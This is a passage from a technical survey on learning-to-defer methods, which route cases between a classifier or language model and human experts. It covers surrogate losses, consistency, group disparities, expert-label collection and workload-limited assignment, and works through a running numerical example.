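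One router for content moderation combined these numbers. The language model had to choose between "no", "yes", "the evidence is inconclusive" and "the policy is inconclusive". A simple regression, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, scored the model's answer, and sigmoid or isotonic scaling turned the score into a probability that the answer was right. Cases with a low probability went to a human moderator. Separating the two inconclusive answers is useful because a senior moderator can resolve missing evidence, while a gap in the policy calls for a new rule.

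With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the system cut the share of cases that went to people from 37% to 16%. ZDNet Korea also reported that it raised accuracy from 81% to 94%, but those figures are F1 scores for predicting whether GPT-4o mini's answer was correct, so they don't measure how accurate the moderation was.

Counts calculated from the published scores are more informative. The test set had about 900 judgements, 150 of them wrong. A cutoff on the gap between the top two answers referred 331 judgements, including 117 of the errors. The trained router referred 148, including 105 of the errors. The error rate on the judgements the machine kept was about 6% under both rules, but the machine kept 84% of all judgements with the router, compared with 63% with the cutoff.

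Which rule is better still depends on the price of a review. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) identifies three situations in which one rule beats another at any reasonable price, for example when it refers fewer cases and misses the same number of errors. Neither rule does so here, since the simple cutoff caught 12 more errors but referred 183 more cases. If moderators are always right, the router is cheaper once a review costs more than about a fifteenth as much as a missed error.

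Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review much higher, at about 0.64 times the cost of an error, and report that the router lowers the expected cost from $132 to $38. But their formula counts each caught error twice, once as a loss avoided and once as a credit. If each is counted once, the router costs as much as about 140 errors and the simple cutoff about 245, compared with 150 for trusting the model on everything. Chow's rule similarly implies that, at that price, only answers with less than a 36% chance of being right are worth reviewing.

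The results were less consistent on the second dataset, 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For three of the nine language models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.2 11B, the router cost the same as the simple cutoff. Asking the models to reason step by step inflated their confidence and worsened their calibration, so the researchers left it out. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and many newer ones reason by default before answering, so the effect of reasoning on calibration needs checking on current systems.

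### Unequal effects on groups

A cutoff that improves the average can leave some people worse off. Suppose the 10,000 people in the example belong to two groups. Group A has 8,000 members, with 6,200 ordinary cases, 1,600 ambiguous and 200 unusual. Group B has 2,000 members, with 800 ordinary cases, 400 ambiguous and 800 unusual, perhaps because the training data included few people like them. For each type of case, the machine's error rate is the same in both groups, and so is the expert's.

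| Who decides | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 342 (4.3%) | 228 (11.4%) | 570 |
| Expert alone | 334 (4.2%) | 136 (6.8%) | 470 |
| Cutoff that defers the ambiguous cases | 230 (2.9%) | 200 (10.0%) | 430 |

The cutoff has the lowest total, but members of group B would be better off if the expert decided every case. Coverage is 80% in both groups, so comparing coverage would not reveal a difference in how the router treats them. On the cases the machine keeps, its error rate is 1.6% for group A and 10.5% for group B. That gap is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 7 without abstention.

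Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that this can happen with real models. They call it an insidious failure because average accuracy usually goes up, so the system seems to work unless someone checks each group. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) highlights their findings that the problem appears when a model relies on spurious correlations, such as a background that usually accompanies one answer, and that the model's accuracy without abstention is a strong indicator of how large the disparity will be. Abstention worked well on models that were equally accurate for every group to begin with, which Jones and colleagues trained by minimising the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error.

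Another remedy is to use different thresholds for different parts of the work. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* that let a network abstain on each possible finding separately and tested both shared and finding-specific thresholds. When the network kept 70% of its predictions, its balanced error, which gives equal weight to patients with and without a disease, fell by 25% to 36%. Finding-specific thresholds vary by disease, not by patient, so they would not necessarily help a group whose X-rays the network reads badly across all diseases.

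A separate cutoff for each group would address that more directly. In the example, sending all of group B's cases to the expert would lower total errors from 430 to 366 and raise the number of readings from 2,000 to 3,600. But the router would have to know who belongs to group B, which may be unlawful if the group is defined by race or sex. Members of group B would also wait longer for an answer. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of such unequal coverage to future work.

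## Training a router on predicted relative accuracy

A confidence cutoff reduces errors in the running example to 430, but 200 of them are on unusual cases where the machine is as confident as it is on ordinary ones. To find those cases, a router has to predict from each case's features how likely the machine is to be right and how likely the expert is. Learning to defer trains such a router on records of past cases, each with its features, the true answer and an expert's answer.

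### The loss and the best rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the goal as one loss for the whole system. It counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the deferred ones:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{e ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here x is the features of a case, y the true answer, h(x) the model's answer and e the expert's. The router's output r(x) is 0 when the model decides the case and 1 when the expert does. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if false, and E is the average over all cases, so L is the error rate of the combined system. An organisation can add a charge for the expert's time to the second term. If a fixed charge replaces the expert's mistakes in that term, the formula becomes Chow's loss.

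Among cases with the same features x, let m(x) be the probability of the most likely answer and q(x) the share that the expert gets right. The best possible model gives the most likely answer, so it is right with probability m(x). The best rule is therefore to defer when q(x) is greater than m(x). If a review costs c, the router should defer when q(x) − c is greater than m(x), which is the cutoff from the previous section calculated separately for each case.

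In the running example, m is 0.99 on ordinary cases, 0.85 on ambiguous ones and 0.80 on unusual ones, and q is 0.97, 0.92 and 0.90. The best rule keeps the 7,000 ordinary cases and defers the other 3,000. The machine makes 70 errors, and the expert makes 160 on the ambiguous cases and 100 on the unusual ones, for a total of 330. All the improvement over the cutoff's 430 errors comes from the unusual cases.

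A real router would not pick out the unusual cases perfectly. If it defers all the ambiguous cases and 700 of the 1,000 unusual ones, but also 350 ordinary cases by mistake, the total is about 367 errors with 3,050 cases deferred. On average, deferring an unusual case saves a tenth of an error and deferring an ordinary one adds a fiftieth. Within the high-scoring group, the router therefore reduces errors as long as it defers fewer than five ordinary cases for each unusual one, whereas picking at random from that group would defer seven.

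### Why training cannot minimise the loss directly

Training adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The system loss counts mistakes, and a very small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same. The loss is therefore flat almost everywhere, and training has no direction to follow.

The problem stays hard even for methods that don't use gradients. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studied a yes-or-no question where the model and the router each divide the cases with a flat boundary, which in two dimensions is a straight line. It assumed that some pair of boundaries makes no errors. Linear programming can quickly find an error-free boundary, if one exists, when there is no deferral, but the paper proved that with deferral no efficient algorithm can guarantee a pair with an error rate even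 slightly below 50% unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, finding two flat boundaries such that the "yes" cases are exactly those on the right side of both. If the expert always says no, the router can defer every case on the wrong side of one boundary, where no is the correct answer. The model then applies the other boundary to the remaining cases. Anyone who could reliably train this router and model could also solve the hard problem.

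An exact search is still possible for small datasets, but it takes too long on large ones. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training case has one yes-or-no variable for its routing and another for whether the model gets it wrong. On 1,000 simulated cases where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, the search had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method.

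### Deferral as an extra class

Most methods therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss whose minimum leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating deferral as one more possible answer:

1. For a question with K possible answers, the network produces K + 1 scores, one for each answer and one for deferring.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
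3. On each training case, the loss is −log(share of the true answer), plus −log(share of deferring) if the expert got the case right.
4. In use, the system defers if deferring has the largest share, and otherwise gives the answer with the largest share.

The average loss over all cases with features x shows why this works. It weights the log-share of each answer by that answer's probability and the log-share of deferring by q(x). The answer probabilities add up to 1, so the weights total 1 + q(x). The average loss is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight, which makes each share its weight divided by 1 + q(x). Dividing by the same number doesn't change which share is largest, so deferring has the largest share exactly when q(x) is greater than m(x).

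If the running example is a yes-or-no question and the network learns the ideal shares, the result is as follows.

| Kind of case | Share of likelier answer | Share of other answer | Share of deferring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.503 | 0.005 | 0.492 | Machine answers |
| Ambiguous | 0.443 | 0.078 | 0.479 | Defer |
| Unusual | 0.421 | 0.105 | 0.474 | Defer |

The gap on ordinary cases is only about 0.01, so slightly wrong shares would send many of them to the expert. Gaps this small occur only where the machine and the expert are almost equally accurate, so a wrong choice on any one case does limited damage. Over 7,000 cases, though, the damage adds up to 140 extra errors.

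The same construction works when some errors are worse than others. Each action's weight is the loss from the worst action on that case minus the action's own loss. For the health insurer that counts a false refusal as 10 and a false grant as 1, granting a valid request gets a weight of 10 and refusing an invalid one gets a weight of 1. If p is the probability that the request is valid, the average weights are 10p for granting and 1 − p for refusing. Refusing has the higher average weight only when p is below 1/11, which matches the earlier result that the insurer should be about 91% certain a request is invalid before refusing it.

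### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions recovers the best rule. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function and training that reaches the minimum. It also assumes that future cases and experts resemble the recorded ones. It doesn't show how well a network of fixed size will perform after training on a few thousand cases.

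Consistency still matters because reasonable-looking losses can lack it. When Mozannar and Sontag tried the loss from Madras and colleagues on CIFAR-10 images, the system learned never to defer. The model's training loss fell towards zero as it fitted the training images, while the expert's loss stayed the same, so keeping every case looked increasingly better than deferring.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a routing error that more data could not fix. The system chooses an expert and also whether to acquire extra information for that expert. Suppose expert A has an expected cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, and expert B has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is A without the information. A natural surrogate multiplies a smooth loss for choosing the expert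 by a smooth loss for acquiring the information. With exponential losses, training then compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 for A with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 for B. It picks B because A's expected cost with the information is so high, even though the best choice doesn't use that information.

### Estimates above 1

In Mozannar and Sontag's design, the share of deferring is q/(1 + q) at the minimum, so an organisation can recover the expert's predicted accuracy, q, by dividing that share by 1 minus itself. For the ambiguous cases, 0.479/0.521 gives the correct value of 0.92. But a real network never reaches the exact minimum, and nothing keeps its share of deferring below one half, so the calculated accuracy can exceed 100%. A share of 0.6, for example, would give 150%.

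The routing may still be correct when the estimate is bad, since it depends only on which share is largest. The error matters when someone uses the estimate itself, for example to subtract the price of a review or to tell the experts how well they are likely to do on a case.

Verma and Nalisnick proposed the one-versus-all loss as a fix in 2022. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) describes it alongside competing losses. It replaces the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers. One classifier for each answer estimates whether that answer is true, and one more estimates whether the expert will be right. Training raises this last estimate when the expert got a case right and lowers it when the expert got one wrong. A separate S-shaped function keeps each output between 0 and 1. The loss is also consistent.

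The fix creates a smaller problem with the model's probabilities. They no longer have to add up to 1 across the possible answers, so after imperfect training the model can assign more than 50% to each of several answers. The system then compares an unreliable estimate of the model's accuracy with a better estimate of the expert's.

### Models with limited capacity

Consistency doesn't guarantee the best system when the model is too simple to fit every case. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases. The expert is perfect on the larger group, which no straight line can sort into yes and no. A straight line can sort the smaller group fairly well. If the model can only draw straight lines and trains on all the cases, its line is a compromise that suits neither group. In the best system, the model learns only the smaller group and the router sends the larger group to the expert.

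The extra-class loss doesn't reliably lead to that result. When the expert gets a training case right, the loss contains both −log(share of the true answer) and −log(share of deferring). Because the two shares compete, the loss on that case can't fall below about 1.39, its value when each share is one half. The loss therefore penalizes the model for not knowing an answer it will never have to give, and a simple model uses up its capacity on cases the expert will handle.

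Mozannar and Sontag therefore added a factor, α, that reduces the weight of the true answer on cases the expert gets right. In simulations with linear models, setting α to 0 raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points over a method that trains the model and the expert-predictor separately, while values of 0.5 and 1 brought no gain. But setting α to 0 gives up the guarantee. On the ordinary cases of the running example, the weights of all the answers would add up to 0.03, the expert's error rate, while deferring would have a weight of 0.97. Deferring would also outweigh the answers on the other cases, so the router would send all 10,000 cases to the expert, who makes 470 errors.

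Mozannar and colleagues changed the loss in 2023. When the expert is wrong, their loss works like an ordinary classification loss. When the expert is right, it is −2 log(share of the true answer + share of deferring), so the model can bring it to zero either by answering correctly or by deferring. They proved that it is realizable-consistent, meaning that if some model and router of the chosen type make no errors together, minimising the loss finds such a pair. The proof requires a type that allows all its scores to be scaled up or down, as linear models do. On simulated data where an error-free pair existed, the system reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the extra-class loss.

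The guarantee rarely applies outside simulations because real data almost never allow an error-free pair. The loss also has local minima, although training reached zero error in the simulated cases that allowed it. The model may be very poor on the cases it defers. It then can't stand in when the experts are away, and its answers on those cases would be bad advice. Mozannar and colleagues offer an extra term that makes the model fit every case, but adding it voids the guarantee.

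They could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is when the cost of deferring is only the expert's error. They also built a family of losses with both properties, including a version for other costs, and bounded how far the system can be from the best rule when training stops early. For the logarithmic loss with no limit on the type of model, the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate loss. To guarantee that the running example comes within 100 errors of the best total, training would have to get within 0.00005 of the surrogate's minimum, which nobody can check for a real network.

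The stronger theory brought no measurable gain in accuracy in the experiments. On hate speech, the best new loss was 92.20% accurate, against 92.18% for one-versus-all. It reached 66.83% on the COMPAS criminal-justice data and 96.80% on photographs, where the best older losses reached 66.67% and 96.75%. Each figure averages three runs, and the standard deviations of the new losses on these tests ranged from 0.25 to 0.85 points.

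### Several experts

When there are several experts, the extra-class design adds one output for each. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) argues that this breaks training even where the loss is consistent. The loss has one term for the true answer and one for every expert who was right, so a case that six of eight experts get right counts seven times as much as a case that none of them do. Cases that many experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them instead of on cases where the choice between machine and expert matters.

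One earlier fix gives credit only to the highest-scoring of the experts who were right. Because the shares must still add up to 1, training lowers the scores of the other correct experts. If two experts are equally good and one starts with a slightly higher score by chance, that one gets the credit, and the gap can grow until the router ignores the other. For the same reason, the router can learn to ignore a specialist who is right on a rare kind of case.

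The paper instead proposes a softmax for the answers and a separate, independent yes-or-no estimate for each expert. On CIFAR-10, with 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated one another, this method reached 91.9% accuracy. A model that never deferred reached 90.8%, and the other methods did worse than that model. The result on forest-cover data, where five other models acted as the experts, is harder to interpret. The system was right 93.4% of the time and its own classifier 94.1%. If both figures cover all the cases, the system would have done better without deferring.

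With one expert, the new loss is an ordinary classification loss plus a loss for predicting whether the expert will be right. If the two parts share no layers of the network, this amounts to the separate training that Raghu and colleagues used in 2019. The expert's record then does not affect what the classifier learns, so a linear classifier would again fail on the two groups described above. Keeping the parts separate therefore makes the most sense for networks large enough to fit all the cases anyway.

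### Training in one stage or two

Joint training fits the model and the router together, while two-stage training fits only the router to a finished model. An organisation that bought its model, or can't change it without a new approval, can only use two-stage training. Montreuil and colleagues describe a consistent loss for routing among fixed predictors, which can include the finished model. Each predictor's cost combines its error and a fee for using it. The loss weights the log of the share the router gives each predictor by how far that predictor's cost falls below a fixed maximum.

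The simplest two-stage method trains a second network to estimate the probability that the expert will be right, and defers when that probability exceeds the model's confidence. This is the best rule if both probabilities are accurate, so the method depends on calibration. In the running example, this method would be enough to achieve 330 errors because the machine's error rates are already fixed.

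Joint training may help by letting the model specialise in the cases it keeps, and by letting a single network learn from both the true answers and the expert's answers, which is useful when data are scarce. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, the expert was perfect on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, their joint method reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the two separate networks. With the full training set, and averaged over experts who knew different numbers of classes, the advantage was about one percentage point.

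The gap was similar in a test that used labels from real people. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator by drawing from the labels that 50 crowdworkers had given each photograph. This annotator was right 95.2% of the time. Their joint method reached 96.3% accuracy, while the separately trained version reached 95.1%, no better than sending every photograph to the annotator.

### The wrong model for the job

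Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, explain why the model that works best alone can be the wrong one to pair with an expert. Training for full automation stops when the gradient of the average loss over all cases is zero. If a router then sends some cases to the expert, and the gradients for those cases don't sum to zero, the gradients for the remaining cases don't either. Some change to the weights would therefore improve the model on the cases it still has to decide.

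In the running example, suppose a model that ignores the ambiguous and unusual cases can cut its error rate on ordinary cases from 1% to 0.8%. Total errors fall from 330 to 316, although this model would do worse than the old one if it had to decide all 10,000 cases.

Okati and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 72 simulated points. The task was to predict a number, and the experts' answers were noisier in some regions than in others. The figures are average squared errors.

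| Model | Router | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to work alone | None | 0.0053 |
| Trained to work alone | Best for that model | 0.0020 |
| Trained to work with experts | Best for the other model | 0.0031 |
| Trained to work with experts | Best for that model | 0.0009 |

The experts alone would have averaged about 0.0038 at the noise levels the researchers set. The specialised model gave the best result with its own router, but with the ordinary model's router it did worse than the ordinary model had. An organisation that updates its model but keeps the old router risks the same problem.

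They also proved which router is best for any fixed model. It defers a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a threshold. If experts have time for every case where they would do better, the threshold is zero, which gives the best rule from the start of this section. Otherwise, the threshold rises until the deferred cases fit the time available. With only 1,000 expert readings in the running example, the router would defer the unusual cases, where each reading prevents 0.10 errors on average, before the ambiguous ones, where each prevents 0.07. That leaves 470 errors, compared with 500 for a confidence cutoff with the same number of readings.

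The expert's loss in this rule has to include how much experts disagree. Five doctors' scattered estimates can average to the right value, but the one doctor who receives the case will probably make an error.

Differentiable triage starts with a model trained on all the training cases and ranks them by the model's loss minus the expert's. It continues training the model only on the cases where this difference is lowest, then ranks the cases again with the updated model and repeats. Once the model is trained, a separate network learns to predict the routing from the features alone, because the true answer and the expert's answer are unknown for a new case. Under mild conditions on the loss and the step size, each round improves the model and routing together, but the method may reach a good solution rather than the best one.

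The researchers compared differentiable triage with four other methods on 24,783 tweets and 10,000 photographs of galaxies, varying the limit on the share of cases that could be deferred. Differentiable triage had the lowest error overall on both datasets, with the limit at 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. However, the experiment overstated the experts' accuracy, because the true answer for each item was the most common answer among its annotators, and the simulated expert drew its answer from the same annotators. The method also needs several human answers for each case. When Mozannar and colleagues ran it on the tweets with only one answer each, its accuracy was 90.6%, lower than that of a plain confidence threshold.

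### Gains over a plain threshold

Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods on 12 tasks, averaging five runs of each. The table shows the accuracy of five of them, in per cent.

| Task | Plain threshold | Separate training | Extra class | One-versus-all | Realizable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, error-free pair exists | 88.2 | 91.8 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 97.9 |
| Simulated, no error-free pair | 79.7 | 83.6 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
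| Photographs, expert knows 5 of 10 classes | 74.7 | 62.1 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Predicting reoffending (COMPAS) | 67.8 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| Photographs, real annotators | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| Hate speech | 92.6 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| Noisy photographs, level 80 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 91.2 |
| Noisy photographs, level 95 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
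| Noisy photographs, level 110 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Noisy photographs, level 125 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.3 |

The realizable loss beats the plain threshold by 5 to 10 points on the three tasks with simulated experts. On the nine tasks with human answers, it does better on four and worse on five, and the average difference is nearly zero. The plain threshold scores highest of all seven methods on four of those nine. Most of these differences are too small to mean much. For example, the noisy-photograph set has about 1,200 images, a fifth of which are used for testing, so one image changes the score by about 0.4 points.

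Mozannar and colleagues recommend that practitioners start with separate training because it often does well and outperforms the plain threshold. But in their own results on human answers, the threshold beats separate training on six of the nine tasks. An organisation would do better to start with the threshold, which is the simplest method, and require any router to beat it on new cases.

The gain often disappears because the best rule is sometimes just a cutoff on the machine's confidence. This is true when the expert is equally accurate on every case, the special case that Madras and colleagues identified. It is also true when the expert finds the same cases hard as the machine does, but the expert's accuracy falls more slowly. A learned router can improve on the best cutoff only if, among cases with the same confidence score, the machine is the better choice on some and the expert on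 others. The simulated experts meet this condition because each knows five kinds of object and guesses at the rest, a pattern that a network can learn from the images. The human annotators' accuracy may have had no such pattern, or one too weak to learn from the available records.

Routing methods differ little in accuracy on hate speech detection. In Mozannar and Sontag's version of the task, with a simulated expert who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, their joint method was right 92.9% of the time and separate training 92.4%. Even a router that knew the expert's exact error rates reached only 93.2%.

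The same experiment showed that a router can worsen the treatment of a group even when the expert treats both groups alike. Harmless tweets in African-American English were wrongly labeled hateful or offensive more often than other harmless tweets. The gap between the two error rates was 0.226 for the model alone, 0.03 for an expert who was equally accurate on all tweets, and 0.449 for the two together with separate training. Joint training did not reduce the gap significantly.

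Before training a router, an organisation can check its own records for a pattern that a router could use. It needs to compare the machine's errors with the expert's on cases that have similar confidence scores, separately for each kind of case that the features can identify. In the running example, the expert makes more errors than the machine on the 8,000 high-scoring cases overall, 310 against 270. Splitting them by kind shows that the expert makes half as many errors as the machine on 1,000 of them.

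## Collecting expert data and allowing for limited expert time

A router learns about experts from records of their work. In the running example, a team can discover that the expert is more accurate than the machine on unusual cases only if it has both the expert's answers and the correct answers for such cases. Most organisations have few such records, and their experts don't have time to read every case on which they would be more accurate than the machine.

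### What the records must contain

A useful record holds the features of the case, the expert's identity and answer, and the true answer. It should also include whether the expert had seen the machine's score and how many cases the expert had already read that day, because both can change the expert's answer.

Past decisions are the cheapest source of expert data. Usually only one expert decided each case, but many methods for training with several experts need every expert's answer on every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* by training a single model for a whole team of fraud analysts. The model takes the features of a case and the identity of an analyst, and predicts whether that analyst would be right. Decisions by the whole team help the model make this prediction for analysts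 with few past decisions.

Records of past decisions are misleading when managers gave the hardest cases to the best people. A senior analyst may then have a worse record than a junior one, and the router will underrate the senior analyst unless its input features capture what made those cases hard. Alves and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating a history in which each fraud alert went to an analyst chosen at random.

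An organisation can also ask experts to label a sample of cases whose answers it already knows. The sample has to be large if the interesting cases are rare. A random 1,000 cases from the running example would include about 100 unusual ones, on which the expert would make about 10 errors and the machine about 20. The measured gap of 10 percentage points between their error rates would have a margin of error of about 10 points. A team of nine experts would have to produce 9,000 readings to get an estimate this imprecise for each of them.

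When nobody knows the correct answer, it helps to have several experts label the same case. If three experts each err on 8% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 1.8%. Experts often get the same cases wrong, so the real figure is higher. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines the experts' answers with the classifier's own prediction to get a consensus label and a quality score, then trains only on cases with a score above 0.5. This makes training possible without verified answers, but it can overstate the accuracy of both the experts and the classifier, because their own answers helped determine the consensus label. Dropping the contested cases may also remove those where the choice between classifier and expert matters most.

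### Outcomes that nobody records

Often the correct answer is known for only some cases, a problem called selective labels. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. A health insurer learns of wrongly refused claims mainly through appeals, which are rare, so an expert who refuses too many claims looks accurate in its records.

Routing also limits which cases get labels. In *To Defer or Not to Defer*, a language model answers questions, and the system learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the question and an expert reads it. In the running example, a confidence cutoff that defers the 2,000 ambiguous cases would therefore yield no labels for the unusual cases, which account for 200 of the machine's 270 remaining errors.

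Overestimating the machine's accuracy then does much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a router can recognise unusual cases and should keep them only if the machine is right on at least 88%, the cutoff from the earlier section on thresholds. The true figure is 80%. If the machine is right on nine or ten of the first ten reviewed cases, which has a 38% chance, the router will start to keep every unusual case. It gets no more labels for these cases, so nothing corrects the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the router continues to defer, and new labels pull the estimate up.

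The paper's remedy is to route cases using the lowest accuracy that the evidence still makes plausible. If the machine is right on nine of the ten cases reviewed so far in a run of 10,000, the formula gives a lower bound of about 20%, so the router would keep deferring. This caution uses up expert time because on ordinary cases, where the machine is right 99% of the time and the cutoff is 95%, the bound would exceed the cutoff only after about 460 reviews.

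Another remedy is to make some choices at random. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study cases that arrive over time, while experts come and go and their accuracy may change. Their router usually takes the option with the highest score but sometimes picks one of the available options at random, each with equal probability. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the router's average excess loss over the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate.

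Two features of that design limit its use. The router receives feedback on whether the machine was right each time the machine answers, which an insurer usually would not have. The system also sometimes picks an answer at random, so a patient would occasionally receive an arbitrary decision. An organisation could avoid this by limiting the randomness to sending extra cases to an expert, as a random audit of machine-decided cases does.

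### Training on few expert labels

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) trained routers after deleting up to 70% of each expert's labels at random. Its method repeatedly estimates the missing answers and which decision-maker suits each case, then retrains the router, the classifier and a model of each expert on the completed data. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. The simple method chooses only among the decision-makers who have an answer for the case.

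| Images | Experts | All labels | 70% missing, simple method | 70% missing, estimated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2 simulated | 75.4 | 67.7 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang pathology slides | 2 human | 89.5 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone microscope images | 8 human | 79.6 | 81.3 | 83.1 |

Estimating the missing labels recovered about half of the loss on the first two datasets. On the third, systems trained on fewer labels did better than the one trained on all of them. The researchers attributed this to differences in annotators' accuracy between the training and test images, which meant that a router trained to favour the best annotator in the training data favoured the wrong one in testing. The labels were also deleted at random, whereas in a workplace an expert's labels are missing for the cases that somebody decided not to send to that expert.

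New staff are a harder problem because the router has no record of them. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) trained one model to summarise any expert from a handful of labelled examples. The model then predicts whether that expert would be right on other images, and its confident predictions serve as extra training data. In tests with ten simulated experts and 20 or more labelled examples for each, the final system quickly approached the accuracy of one trained on complete labels.

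The simulated experts made the task easy. On the ten-class datasets, each expert was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two, so two examples of each class were enough to reveal the pattern. With a real expert, it would take at least 100 examples of each kind of case to distinguish 90% accuracy on one kind from 97% on another.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, route decisions without training a router. If the conformal prediction set contains only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, the method chooses the expert who is best at distinguishing between the answers in the set. For example, if the set contains "cat" and "dog", it picks the expert who was right most often on past images where the true label and the expert's answer were each either "cat" or "dog".

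On CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people, the method reached 99.57% accuracy, compared with 92% to 94% for the models alone. It also made up to 11 times fewer requests per expert consulted than a rule that always asked the most accurate person. Replacing an expert requires no retraining, only a record of the new person's answers. The researchers used about 20 past answers per class for each person. They reported accuracy at whichever error setting scored highest, so a new deployment would probably do somewhat worse.

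The method would help little in the running example. On a yes-or-no question, any uncertain set contains both answers, so the method always picks the expert with the best overall record. It would also leave the unusual cases with the machine, as a confidence cutoff does.

### Room for 2,000 reviews

Suppose the expert in the running example has time for only 2,000 of the 3,000 cases on which the expert is more accurate than the machine. Expert reading prevents an average of 0.10 errors per unusual case and 0.07 per ambiguous case, so the expert should read all 1,000 unusual cases and 1,000 of the 2,000 ambiguous ones. The expert then makes 100 errors on the unusual cases and 80 on the ambiguous ones. The machine makes 150 on the remaining ambiguous cases and 70 on the cases outside the 3,000, for a total of 400. Choosing the 2,000 cases by the machine's confidence alone would select only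 ambiguous ones and raise the total to 430.

| Readings available | Errors if the router recognises each kind | Errors if confidence alone picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 470 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 430 |
| 3,000 | 330 | 435 |

In the last row, the confidence rule has sent every ambiguous case to the expert, so it fills the other 1,000 places mostly with ordinary cases, on which the expert is worse than the machine.

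A router also has to be more accurate when expert time is short. The imperfect router in the previous section, which caught 700 unusual cases and wrongly flagged 350 ordinary ones, beat the confidence cutoff when the expert had time for every case it deferred. If the expert can read only 2,000 cases, reading those 1,050 first and filling the remaining places with ambiguous cases gives about 440 errors, more than using confidence alone. Reading a flagged case prevents only 0.06 errors on average, fewer than reading an ambiguous one. The flagged cases should be read first only if they include fewer than one ordinary case for every three unusual ones.

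To stay within a limit on expert time, a team could rank all its cases by the expected benefit of an expert reading and defer the highest-ranked ones. Both Nguyen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues object that this requires all the cases in advance, whereas real systems often have to decide each case as it arrives. They build the expert's share of the work into training instead. Their objection is weaker for an office that collects a day's cases and routes them together. A share fixed in training also can't change with the staff rota.

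### Several experts with daily limits

Alves and colleagues let managers set workload limits while the system is in use. For each batch of cases, such as a day's work, managers enter how many each analyst can read. A solver then looks for the assignment with the highest sum of predicted probabilities that each decision will be correct.

Assigning the whole batch together matters because the best analyst for one case may be more useful on another. Suppose analysts A and B can each take one case. A has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and 90% on the second, while B has 90% and 60%. Giving A the first case and B the second yields 1.55 right answers on average, while the reverse yields 1.80.

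The system was tested on an artificial dataset of bank account applications, modelled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts who each had about 2,900 past decisions. Rejecting an honest applicant counted as a much smaller error than accepting a fraudulent one. The system lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The result is limited because no real analysts took part and the test gave the classifier only about a tenth of the alerts, whereas a real company could give it any number.

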